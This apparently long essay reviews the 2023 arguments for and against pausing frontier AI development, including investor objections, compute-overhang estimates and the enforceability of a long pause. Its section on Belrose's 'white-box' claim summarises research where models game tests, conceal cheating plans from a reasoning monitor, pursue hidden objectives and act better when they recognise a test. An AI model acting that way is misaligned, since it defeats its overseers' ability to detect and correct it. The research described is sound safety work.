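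These executives and officials tended to treat three claims as one: that rivals would not stop, would catch up, and would be less careful with what they built. Each claim needs different evidence, and they offered little for any of the three.

The most plausible claim was that rivals would keep going. In support, Rounds cited the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, in which, he said, loitering munitions had chosen targets without human involvement. The witnesses agreed with him that dozens of countries had already put some AI into weapons. But none of these weapons depended on training a model larger than GPT-4, so countries could have kept them all and still observed the letter's pause. Gaetz's example from space showed what may happen when one country holds back without an agreement, but nobody in either exchange about the letter mentioned asking the Chinese government whether it would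 agree to one. The best evidence that rivals would refuse came from an American company, Google's parent Alphabet, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said he wouldn't comply with the call to pause, according to Prakash.

Whether rivals would catch up depends on how far behind they were and how fast they were moving. Suppose a rival starts *m* months behind and advances at a fraction *r* of the leader's former pace. If the leader makes no progress for six months, then afterwards

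remaining gap = *m* − 6*r* months

If the leader paused for six months, a rival that started a year behind and matched the leader's old pace would still be six months behind at the end. If export controls cut the rival's pace in half, it would be nine months behind. A rival that started only four months behind and kept up the full pace would end two months ahead. These figures assume that the rival doesn't copy the leader. A rival that relied on the leader's published methods or stolen models would slow down when the leader did.

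Nobody gave a figure for the size of the American lead. Lospinoso quoted the National Security Commission's 2021 warning that China would surpass the United States within a decade if trends continued, and Matheny noted China's stated aim of becoming the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A forecast or a goal doesn't measure the current gap, and neither remark was about a six-month pause. Nakasone relied only on his conversations with experts. In 2025, the dispute over a pause turned to measurements of the American lead.

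The claim that rivals would be less careful had the least support. Rounds said America's competitors seemed to have voiced much less concern about the ethics of AI. Schmitt described China's use of AI for mass surveillance, and Sankar described its rules on political content. These are good reasons not to want the Chinese government to dominate AI, but a repressive government can still be careful about losing control of AI, and the rule Sankar objected to restrained Chinese developers. Bove reports that China was ahead of the United States in regulating AI and that censorship laws had limited the data available to some Chinese companies.

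Chinese and American companies both released chatbots carelessly. When the Chinese company Baidu launched its chatbot in March 2023, its chief executive, Robin Li, admitted that it wasn't perfect and said he was releasing it because "the market demands it". Pringle recalls that Google's Bard had also made mistakes at its launch.

Someone who opposes a pause mainly to protect military or commercial power needs only the first two claims, because even a careful rival with better AI threatens that power. Rounds said he was looking at the question from the standpoint of American security. Someone who opposes a pause because they think it would make AI more dangerous to everyone also needs evidence that the country or company gaining ground would handle AI worse.

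### The advocates' answer on China

The Future of Life Institute had replied to this objection in its FAQ on 31 March, before most of these speakers made it. The institute said that the pause would affect only the largest developers' frontier training runs, that six months was too short for others to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by building AI that may be uncontrollable.

FLI's point about six months directly contradicted what Martell would say in May, and FLI gave no more evidence than he did. In the sum above, FLI was assuming that *m* was greater than 6*r*. That may well have been true in 2023, but it doesn't support a longer pause. A rival still six months behind after a six-month pause would catch up if the pause lasted a year. Anyone who wanted the pause to last until developers could show their systems were safe would have needed China to stop too, or a way to slow it down.

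FLI's remark about winning was the more important one, because it challenged the assumption that a lead is worth having. If an advanced system would escape its builder's control, building it first is no advantage. But Gates and Matheny were thinking of controllable systems used by people who wanted to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. With that sort of danger, it matters a great deal who has the better model. Even in FLI's scenario, a careful developer could use a lead to work on making its system controllable while the others were still behind. The lead would help only if the developer were willing to slow down at some point, and none of the opponents said when the United States should.

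## Mid-2023: the investors' case, and what happened in the six months

Marc Andreessen thought the United States should not slow AI development at all. He had co-written an early web browser and co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. His nearly 7,000-word essay of 6 June 2023, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), became the best-known investor's case against restricting AI. He wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023). The essay was aimed at more than the pause letter. It attacked proposals to ban AI or bomb data centres and didn't discuss a six-month halt separately. But Andreessen wanted companies of every size to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can", which rules out even a short halt.

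### Andreessen's argument

He began with the benefits people would lose. He argued that human intelligence improves almost every outcome in life and that AI would give everyone more of it. Every child would have a patient tutor and every scientist a tireless collaborator, while new medicines and faster productivity growth would make people healthier and richer. He called developing and spreading AI a "moral obligation".

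The benefits lost to a pause would depend on how long it lasted. Under the letter's proposal, GPT-4 would have stayed in use, and companies could have kept building tutors and assistants with it. If development had then resumed at its old pace, a six-month halt would have delayed the gains from later models by six months. An indefinite moratorium like the one Yudkowsky proposed might have prevented those gains altogether, so this argument is much stronger against his proposal than against FLI's.

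Andreessen called it a category error to fear that AI would decide to kill people. He argued that AI was "math – code – computers", that it was not alive, and that it could no more want something than a toaster could. He asked those who disagreed what testable hypothesis they had, what would prove it false, and how anyone would know they were entering a danger zone. He said they mostly replied that he couldn't prove AI wouldn't kill people.

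These were good questions, and the pause letter had not answered them. FLI had named a model that nobody should exceed, but it had not specified a test result that would show danger. Andreessen was also asking for less than LeCun, who wanted evidence of real harm, because researchers can test a hypothesis before anyone gets hurt. Researchers cannot safely test whether AI would cause human extinction, but they can test some of the steps that might lead to it, such as whether a model deceives its examiners or evades limits on its actions. But Andreessen proposed no such tests, and his plan did not require companies to run any.

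Andreessen did not hold his own claims to the same standard. He wrote that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will", without saying what would prove him wrong. His toaster comparison also fails, because a program needn't be alive to pursue a goal, as chess programs show. In marginal notes on the essay, the writer Alan Jacobs pointed out that Andreessen called AI infinitely compassionate when discussing its benefits and mere code when discussing its dangers. Jacobs saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone either, but he thought Andreessen had answered the question with name-calling.

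Much of the name-calling concerned motives. Andreessen borrowed an idea from economists, who divide the supporters of a restriction into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in it, and "bootleggers", who profit from it, as smugglers profited from Prohibition. He said the bootleggers usually win. He gave the example of the biggest banks, which reformers wanted to break up after the 2008 financial crisis. By his account, the banks shaped the resulting law and grew larger. He thought the bootleggers in AI were chief executives who wanted rules to protect them from start-ups and free open-source software. He conceded that both groups' arguments deserved to be judged on their merits, but he then described AI-risk researchers as people "paid to be doomers" and their movement as a cult.

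The bootlegger theory is more convincing for licensing than for a pause. An established company may welcome a licence that newcomers can't afford, but a halt to training beyond GPT-4 would have hurt OpenAI the most and given its competitors time to catch up.

Andreessen accepted that AI would help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He proposed enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence. That may work against fraud, but Matheny had warned the Senate in April about cyberweapons and bioweapons for which there was no reliable defence.

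Andreessen thought the greatest risk was that China would achieve global dominance in AI. He mainly objected to the Chinese government using AI to control its population and exporting that system to other countries, whereas Gates had feared cyberattacks. He proposed Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose."

This fits badly with the rest of his essay. He argued that nobody could stop AI because it was made of mathematics and code, anyone could learn to build it from free courses, and it would soon be everywhere, like air. If so, the United States would struggle to keep a lead. He also wanted no regulatory barriers to open-source AI, which Chinese developers can download as easily as anyone else.

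Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who was president of FLI, took the opposite view that September in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*. He said the sites that housed large AI systems drew so much power that one could detect them from space. He called the China problem "overhyped" and said lobbyists used it to block regulation. China had restrained its technology companies more than America had, he said, because the Communist Party feared that one of them might build a superintelligence and overthrow it. He argued that each government could therefore restrain its own companies first and negotiate with the other afterwards. Tegmark may have been right about the Party's fears, but a government that fears superintelligence may still want models somewhat better than its rival's.

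### The manifesto and the cost of delay

On 16 October, Andreessen (2023) restated his faith in technology in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He described medicine as being in the "stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). In another passage, quoted by 404 Media, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". This went further than his argument in June, when he had presented faster progress as a moral duty.

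Delaying a useful medicine does cost lives. But anyone who counts those deaths must also count the deaths that a delay might prevent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that new AI models would save 100,000 lives a year, so that a six-month delay would cost 50,000. If the delay also reduced the chance of a disaster that killed all eight billion people by one in 100,000, it would save 80,000 lives on average:

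8,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 80,000

If a pause reduced the risk by only one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives and be a mistake. Andreessen's accusation therefore holds only if the risk is close to zero or a pause would barely reduce it. In June he had assumed that the risk was close to zero. Pause advocates hadn't shown whether a pause would reduce the risk, or by how much.

### Hoffman, Khosla and what they stood to gain

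LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman did address the six-month pause directly, calling it "foolish" and "anti-humanist" at a London festival on 13 September (Prakash, 2023, *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development as ‘foolish’*). He wanted development to go faster and said larger models could be more sophisticated and therefore safer. Like LeCun, he pointed out that people drove cars before anyone invented safety features for them. City AM's *Linkedin founder slams efforts to rein in AI as ‘anti-humanist’* reports that he also expected bad actors to ignore a pause while good ones fell behind.

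His most concrete example of a benefit lost to caution was an AI medical assistant. In Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman confronts the AI critics*, he said that the world had five billion smartphones but fewer than a billion people had access to a doctor. He cited a book by a Microsoft researcher as evidence that GPT-4 could already diagnose illness better than most general practitioners. He said companies were restricting this use because of medical regulation and fear of lawsuits. If he was right, patients were losing out because of limits on an existing model. A pause on training larger models would not have added to those limits, and companies could have spent the six months making GPT-4 more useful to patients.

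The investor Vinod Khosla mostly questioned why Elon Musk had signed the letter. "Elon is behind," he said in May, as quoted by Stars and Stripes (2023), adding that he "80%" suspected Musk of wanting a slowdown so that he could catch up. Musk had recently incorporated a company, X.AI. According to Business Insider's *Elon Musk's call to slow AI development is likely a ploy* (2023), just after signing he had also bought 10,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, for a project at Twitter. His company later trained Grok-3, which was far above the letter's GPT-4 threshold. Musk was the most prominent signatory to start an AI company around the time of the letter, and his actions are hard to reconcile with its request for a pause.

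Andreessen, Hoffman and Khosla accused others of self-interest but had financial interests in AI themselves. Andreessen wrote that he and his firm were "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they could. Hoffman was an early investor in OpenAI and a co-founder of Inflection AI, a chatbot company that raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. Albergotti (2023) reported in *Vinod Khosla on how AI will ‘free humanity from the need to work’* that Khosla became OpenAI's first venture capital investor in 2019. A pause could have hurt all three investors and benefited Musk.

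None of this settles whether a pause was a good idea, because whether larger models are dangerous doesn't depend on who profits from them. Andreessen suspected that leading companies wanted rules that would keep others out, and Khosla suspected that a company that was behind wanted the leader to stop. One can find a selfish motive like these for almost any position. The investors may also have believed in AI before they invested, since people who expect it to do a great deal of good have a reason to invest in it. Financial interest matters more when a speaker asks to be taken on trust, so Hoffman's claim that larger models would be safer needed evidence from someone who had not invested in building them.

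### Six months without a pause

No major laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported in September that work was "still charging ahead". Gizmodo (2023) compared the supposed pause to a starting gun, noting that OpenAI had released new models and that Meta and Amazon had moved resources into AI.

OpenAI came closest to complying with the letter, though by coincidence. On 13 April, Sam Altman told an MIT audience by video that an earlier version of the letter had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said, as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023). He complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" and said OpenAI had waited six months between training GPT-4 and releasing it. He also said the company was doing other work on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues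 the letter had left out, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*.

So for at least part of the six months, the leading laboratory was not training the obvious successor to its best model. But it had not committed to waiting the full six months, and outsiders couldn't check what else it was training. FLI had asked for a public and verifiable pause, and Altman's remark was only public. His criticism of the letter was partly fair, because developers can make an existing model more capable by connecting it to tools or training it further, and it is unclear when that produces a system "more powerful than GPT-4".

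The laboratories' failure to pause is good evidence that a request alone won't stop them. A laboratory that stopped alone would have fallen behind, and it could not confirm that the others had stopped too. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

The episode is much weaker evidence about a legal moratorium. A law applies to every company in a country and punishes those that break it, so a company that ignores an open letter may still obey a law. FLI had also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop quickly, and no government did. We can conclude that such a law was hard to pass in 2023, but not that companies would have defied it. The episode also doesn't prove that companies will never stop voluntarily, since some paused parts of their own training in 2026 after their models caused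 security incidents.

### What FLI said the letter had achieved

When the six months ended in September, Tegmark said he had never expected an immediate pause. He told Albergotti that his main aim had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, because many had kept quiet for fear of looking like "Luddite scaremongers". FLI had given a similar purpose in its FAQ of 31 March, so this was not simply a later excuse. But the letter had called on laboratories to stop "immediately", and readers could hardly have known that its organiser did not expect the laboratories to do so.

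By then Tegmark was also asking for something different. He wanted an agency like the US drug regulator, and companies would have to wait until they could show it that their systems were safe. Any pause would happen because a company could not yet meet the standard. Albergotti asked whether it would be too late once there was something to test, and Tegmark replied that governments regulate even the research at laboratories that work on dangerous viruses. When Albergotti said that a lab leak had happened anyway, Tegmark took that as a reason for stronger rules.

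The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (21 September 2023) reported that since March the EU had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings, the White House had called emergency meetings, and polls had shown widespread concern. Gary Marcus, who signed the letter, said, "No new laws have passed." The institute called for registration of large pools of computing power, audits, and licences that depended on proof of safety. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said the "steering wheel and brakes" for AI didn't exist yet.

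Hoffman thought the letter had done harm. He told Axios that its authors were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the AI developers they needed to persuade. The strongest evidence against him is the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation, published on 30 May. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, though none of them had signed the pause letter. Hoffman did not sign the statement. When his interviewer on Masters of Scale asked about the pause letter, he instead called this statement naive, because AI could also help prevent pandemics and deal with climate change.

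The statement fits Tegmark's account, in which the letter made it acceptable to voice such fears. But the signatories had other reasons to speak up that spring. GPT-4 had come out in March, and Hinton had left Google to talk freely about the dangers. Companies would also have had to do much less to follow the statement than to follow the letter.

On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report their largest training runs. On 1 and 2 November, Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Aguirre had told Axios that the British process was the best hope for slowing AI down and that China had to play a leading part. China attended and signed the summit's declaration, which did not commit its signatories to a pause.

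It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. The European Commission had proposed its AI law in 2021. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, as Matheny, who opposed a pause, had recommended in April. The polls FLI cited can't separate the letter's effect from that of ChatGPT, which millions of people had tried by then. The letter's influence on debate is easier to trace. Senator Rounds brought it up at the hearing on 19 April, Altman had to answer questions about it at MIT, and both criticised it.

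## September 2023: the argument that a pause would make AI less safe

In September 2023, as the letter's six months ran out, people debated pausing AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. According to its announcement, *Debate series*, the debate began on 16 September with three posts. Most of the argument was over the post by Nora Belrose, who worked at the research group EleutherAI on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models.

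In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. She predicted that alignment researchers would have no stronger models to test their ideas on, and that development would move to less careful groups and countries. Computing power would also build up during the pause, causing a sudden jump in AI's abilities when it ended. Unlike LeCun's objection, hers could persuade someone who thinks AI might kill everyone.

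### Learning from stronger models

Belrose argued that because nobody gets a complex system right the first time, developers have to see an AI misbehave, work out a correction and apply it. She said a pause would break this feedback loop because researchers would have only models like GPT-4, which they could already align "pretty well". She credited this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Users could still trick GPT-4 into giving harmful answers, but she thought this showed only that it could be manipulated, just as well-meaning people can be.

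Her evidence came from the years before GPT-3's release in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. She called this the last "pause" and thought it had gone badly, because researchers wrote theory they couldn't test and some of it misled the field. Her examples included Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Daniel Filan, another participant, objected that Bostrom had got some things right and had described roughly the direction alignment research later took. Scott Alexander, who wrote *Pause For Thought*, concluded that a few of Bostrom's practical guesses were right but most now seemed outdated.

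The comparison with the years before 2020 is weak, because researchers would still have had GPT-4 during a pause. Alexander had asked a few alignment researchers, who said they still had plenty of work to do on it. A reader commenting on *How to think about slowing AI*, Zach Stein-Perlman's essay for the same debate, pointed out that interpretability researchers were still working on models no larger than GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

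Interpretability soon made progress without a frontier model. In October 2023, Anthropic researchers reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* that they had separated the activity inside a tiny language model into thousands of features, many of which responded to something recognisable, such as Arabic script. In May 2024, they applied the method to a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. A pause at GPT-4's level would not have prevented the first experiment, but a strong model can also help do the research. In May 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations of what individual neurons in GPT-2 did.

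### The white-box claim

Belrose was optimistic about alignment partly because neural networks are what she called "white boxes", meaning that developers can read and change every number inside them. Parents and dog trainers cannot do this with a brain, so they rely on rewards, punishments and examples, which still work fairly well. She therefore thought that shaping an AI should be easier than raising a child.

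A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. To train it, developers first choose a measure of error. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how a small change to each weight would affect that error, and the results together form the gradient. Training repeats one small adjustment many times:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

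Belrose thought this procedure, gradient descent (GD), was almost impossible to trick, because the calculation covers everything in the network. "If the AI is secretly planning to kill you, GD will notice this," she wrote, and will almost surely make the plan less likely. She argued that training favours the simplest network that performs well, and that a plan to kill people doesn't help a model earn better ratings.

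But developers can read every weight in a model without knowing what the weights mean. The gradient shows only how each weight affects the error that developers chose to measure. An honest model and one that behaves well only during training can give identical answers in training, so the measured error can't distinguish them. Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes raised this possibility in the debate. If a model says nice things to the people who have power over it while pursuing different goals, its good behaviour tells us little about those goals. Belrose's point about simplicity is a possible answer, but a model good at planning may need little extra machinery to work out how to please its trainers. The debate left the question unresolved.

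*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) supported her on the value of access. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit errors in the automatic grader that scored its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the goal. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the data. The researchers had also planted the goal, so there was certainly something to find.

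Anthropic then gave the same problem to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent working alone found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and that the rate rose to 42% when a second agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations. Most attempts still failed, but the agents did some of the work of alignment research, which supports Belrose's case for keeping access to stronger models.

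Later evidence was less favourable to her claim about gradient descent. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) studied a model that wrote out its reasoning before it answered. The model learned to cheat on programming tasks by getting the tests to pass without solving the problem, and it often stated this intention in its reasoning. The researchers had a second model read that reasoning and penalised the first whenever it revealed a plan to cheat. After enough of this training, the first model still cheated but no longer wrote down its intention. Gradient descent had reduced the measured error, which depended on what the second model could detect.

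Other researchers reduced deceptive behaviour but couldn't be sure how far to trust the result. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, looked for covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. OpenAI's o3 model took such actions in 13% of test runs, but only 0.4% after the researchers trained it to reason about rules against deception. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition itself made covert actions less common, so some of the improvement may disappear outside a test.

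Access to a model's internals also helped expose this problem. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published the same year, Anthropic reported that when it suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more in some tests.

Researchers could not have learned all this from GPT-4, since OpenAI trained o3 later and with different methods. So Belrose was right that researchers would learn things from stronger models that they could not learn from weaker ones. But the new models also introduced some of the problems researchers were studying, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that GPT-4's good behaviour was a poor guide to its successors' behaviour.

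*Pause For Thought* cites an anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory, who argued against Belrose in the same debate that a pause might help alignment go better even if it is already going well. The researcher said that greater optimism about alignment would not change their view of a pause, because what matters is how much a pause improves the outcome.

### How large is the compute overhang?

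A compute overhang is computing power that becomes available during a pause and can be used all at once when the pause ends. Belrose feared an overhang because she thought almost all the risk of losing control of AI came from sudden jumps in ability. If each system is only a little stronger than the last, people can correct its faults with help from older systems they have already tested. Yudkowsky wanted the opposite policy, but he also thought most of the danger came from having to succeed on the first critical attempt.

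Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. After *t* years, the growth is

2^(*t*/2.5)

Four doublings in ten years give a 16-fold gain (2⁴), and eight in twenty years give a 256-fold gain (2⁸). The letter's six months give a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so a company that spent the same amount on training after the pause would have about 15% more computing power. Both that gain and the 16-fold gain after ten years are much smaller than the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which was about seventy-fold by the early estimate FLI cited.

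But developers were also spending more each year. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five a year. Cheaper computing explains a factor of only about 1.3 a year, and most of the rest came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. If these trends had all continued during a six-month pause, the largest possible training run would have at least doubled. Fourfold annual growth gives a 16-fold increase over two years, as much as Belrose's hardware trend gives in ten years.

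Investment during a pause would depend on what companies expect. A company that is certain the pause will last six months has good reason to keep building data centres and collecting training data. If it doesn't know when it can use them, or whether a regulator will approve its planned model, it may delay the investment. A long halt to training could also slow hardware progress by reducing demand for AI chips. But graphics chips have many other uses, as Belrose pointed out, and companies would still need computers to run their existing models.

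A larger training run doesn't improve a model in proportion. Belrose herself noted that returns diminish, and used this to argue that AI would progress gradually if nobody interfered. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that a language model's error fell roughly in proportion to

compute^−0.05

At that rate, 15% more compute cuts the error by less than 1%, 16 times as much cuts it by about 13%, and 256 times as much by about 24%. The same formula gives a cut of only about 19% for the seventyfold increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so small reductions in error can bring large gains in ability. Still, the diminishing returns that led Belrose to expect gradual progress also limit the damage an overhang could do.

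Better training methods could add to the jump in capabilities when a pause ends, depending on the rule. If a law limits only training compute, developers can use each new method in the models they are still allowed to train, and those models will improve gradually during the pause. If it forbids any model more capable than GPT-4, some of those gains have to wait until the pause ends. Existing models could improve in either case. Belrose noted that a model does better when it can generate several ideas, compare them and check its work, and cheaper computing makes this more affordable.

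Belrose accepted that governments could lift a pause gradually. If a ten-year halt had left room for a 16-fold increase in training compute, they could double the limit every six months, and developers would take two years to reach the full increase. Training compute was growing at about that rate before the pause. She doubted that governments would keep to such a careful schedule, and thought that permitted compute would in any case grow faster than hardware normally improves.

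Manheim proposed a regulator resembling the US Food and Drug Administration, which would quickly approve small models and examine frontier models for dangerous abilities. The pause would last only until the regulator was ready, and because it would approve models one at a time, there might be no single day when everyone could start training again. Belrose's overhang is a serious problem for a long halt that ends suddenly, but much less of one under this plan. Manheim was surprised by how often opponents attacked something different from what supporters wanted.

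The historical evidence for overhangs is thin. The research group AI Impacts looked for them in other technologies and concluded there were none. One reader replied that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, while progress in AI might be limited by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses. In a discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, figures for naval tonnage from 1865 to 2011 seemed to show an overhang in the US Navy between the world wars, when treaties limited warships. They also showed a possible overhang in Italy, but none in the other great powers.

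Belrose noted that most pause proposals did not restrict hardware progress. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, proposes stopping it too and calls hardware the only physical choke point in the AI supply chain. Stopping hardware progress would remove most of the overhang, but governments would have to restrict a much larger industry.

### Where the work would go

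Belrose thought a worldwide pause very unlikely, so she asked what would happen if only the United States and some of its allies paused. She expected the least cautious researchers to join companies in other countries, perhaps by working remotely. Secret laboratories could rent computers abroad. Governments outside the agreement would invest more in AI while they had the chance. In the countries that paused, safety researchers might need official approval for their experiments, which would slow the work that the pause was supposed to help.

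These are predictions, and Belrose admitted that some were probably wrong. They are least convincing for a six-month pause, which would leave little time to move abroad and set up a laboratory, and more plausible for a pause of several years. *We're not ready*, an essay by an advocate of a worldwide pause, raises a different worry. It warns that badly designed rules could work like an honour system, with people worried about the risks leaving AI development while others race ahead. Its author was unsure whether a partial pause would be good.

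The risk of sudden progress is greatest when these problems combine. As rival countries catch up, a government comes under pressure to end its pause early and all at once. In an email quoted in *Pause For Thought*, Stein-Perlman described a scenario in which the United States pauses training, notices China gaining, and lets its companies use all the computing power that has built up. Such a pause could be worse than none, even for someone who would have supported a longer one.

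### Waiting until just before the danger

If safety researchers need strong models, and a pause gives rivals time to catch up, it may be better to pause later. Developers would get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and work on safety. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* had already listed this idea among the reasons people gave for not slowing down.

Alexander called this a "surgical pause". It would begin when the leading developers were about to build something dangerous, and last almost as long as their lead allowed. If China were two years behind, he wrote, the right length would seem to be 1.9999 years. The figure was a joke, since nobody could measure the lead that precisely, and he said supporters wanted wide safety margins. A leading laboratory could pause this way alone, but it could stop for longer if its competitors agreed to stop too.

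Stein-Perlman gave the fullest argument for waiting. He used "crunch time" for the period shortly before anyone deploys an AI powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe. He expected safety research to be especially productive then, because researchers could study systems close to the dangerous one. A temporary halt before then might shorten crunch time, because progress could speed up afterwards and make up some of the lost time. For example, a six-month halt might delay the dangerous system by only three months while cutting crunch time from twelve months to nine.

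He therefore thought it would be "great" if all the leading laboratories slowed down together during crunch time, but "bad" if they did so in 2023. He also opposed an immediate American moratorium, but thought a strong global treaty would be great unless it collapsed, because it would stop unsafe work everywhere.

Nobody knew how to recognise crunch time. Some readers of Stein-Perlman's essay thought it had already begun with GPT-4. He believed it had not, and expected the laboratories to see it coming about a year ahead because their models would have nearly dangerous abilities. But a later essay, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, says developers will probably be unsure even once they are in crunch time. It also warns that staying in crunch time longer gives thieves more time to steal a powerful model's weights, the risk that Matheny had described to the Senate.

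The anonymous researcher proposed using tests to decide when to pause. A company might have to pause once its model could complete 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and keep running without human help, succeeding at each step 80% of the time. It could continue only after showing it had dealt with the risk. This would be more precise than waiting for a general sense of danger, but the later findings on test awareness are a problem for it, because a model that recognises a test might hide an ability, and the pause would then start too late. Tests during training would also fail to protect anyone if the model could escape before developers finished them.

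In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wanted a long pause on large training runs to begin soon, because he thought people were "radically unprepared on a technical level" for AI smarter than humans and would have very little time to work out how to make it safe once it existed. If he was right about how hard the problem is, stopping a year or two before a dangerous system is built would not be enough.

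*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, supports both stronger models and restraint. The author argues that AI systems could do much of the alignment research, but that developers still need enough time at each stage to make sure the next systems won't destroy humanity. A timed pause could provide that time if the systems were already strong enough to help and not yet strong enough to cause a disaster. Governments would need to have laws, chip tracking and any international agreement ready in advance to use that interval, and treaties usually take years to negotiate.

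## September 2023: the argument that a long pause becomes unenforceable

Several of Belrose's objections apply to a pause that ends too early or too suddenly. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the September debate, was more worried about a pause that lasts too long. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with a world of minimal regulation. By advanced AI he meant systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. He was unsure whether a brief pause would help or harm, but thought an indefinite one would probably do more harm than good. He also thought that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

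### Why a temporary pause might last

Barnett thought governments could end up with an indefinite pause in three ways. They might ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They might regulate it so strictly that nobody builds it. He thought the United States had done this with nuclear power, whose capacity has barely grown since 1990 although new plants are legal. Or they might extend a pause they had meant to keep short. Germany declared a three-month nuclear moratorium in 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, and later closed all its plants.

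Barnett expected a pause to be extended by default, because he saw no way to prove that a new AI system is safe. He doubted that companies required to rule out a model's hidden intentions before release could do so within decades, or perhaps centuries. A long pause would also build up a compute overhang, so governments might be afraid to end it. People who wanted to protect their jobs could join the campaign and keep the pause going.

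This is a good argument against a pause that ends only when someone proves safety, the kind FLI had moved towards by April 2023. It is weaker against a law with an expiry date, since legislators would have to vote to prolong it. The German case is also weaker than it looks, because Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002 and postponed the closures only in 2010, so the moratorium revived an existing policy. Barnett didn't explain how he arrived at 10% to 50%, and a range that wide is hard to prove wrong.

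*Pause For Thought* quotes Manheim conceding that he was "mostly convinced" that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, longer than he had expected. He did not believe governments would keep a rule once everyone agreed it had become irrelevant. In the comments under Barnett's essay, he said he wanted permanent restrictions on dangerous systems. Barnett replied that he was fine with such rules if anyone knew how to write them, but that a moratorium normally means not building the technology at all until the moratorium ends.

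### Tax havens

Barnett expected that, without something like a world government, some country would break an agreement to pause AI. Because AI could do the work of people, he thought a country that broke the agreement might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He considered this a far greater temptation than the gains from being a tax haven. Governments have never managed to get rid of tax havens, despite their strong common interest in taxing capital, because any country that sets a low rate attracts money from the others.

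Defecting from a pause in 2023 would have been harder than becoming a tax haven, which takes little more than a law and some banks, because training a frontier model required thousands of advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that a single company, ASML, makes the lithography machines for such chips and that another, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors. Other countries can therefore refuse to supply a defector. The comparison with tax havens fits better once a defector no longer needs many chips.

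AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), a reply to Barnett, Belrose and Scott Alexander, gives a reason to doubt that governments would feel the temptation so strongly. Policymakers have only other people's word that AI will make their country rich, and people have made similar promises about many other technologies.

### How fast the cost falls

Barnett's case depends on training becoming cheap. The price of computation, he wrote, has halved every two to three years since 1945. He imagined an international ban that raised the cost of making hardware by 1000%, which makes it eleven times as expensive. The number of halvings needed to undo this is

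log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5

At two to three years each, that takes 7 to 10 years, or about a decade, as Barnett said.

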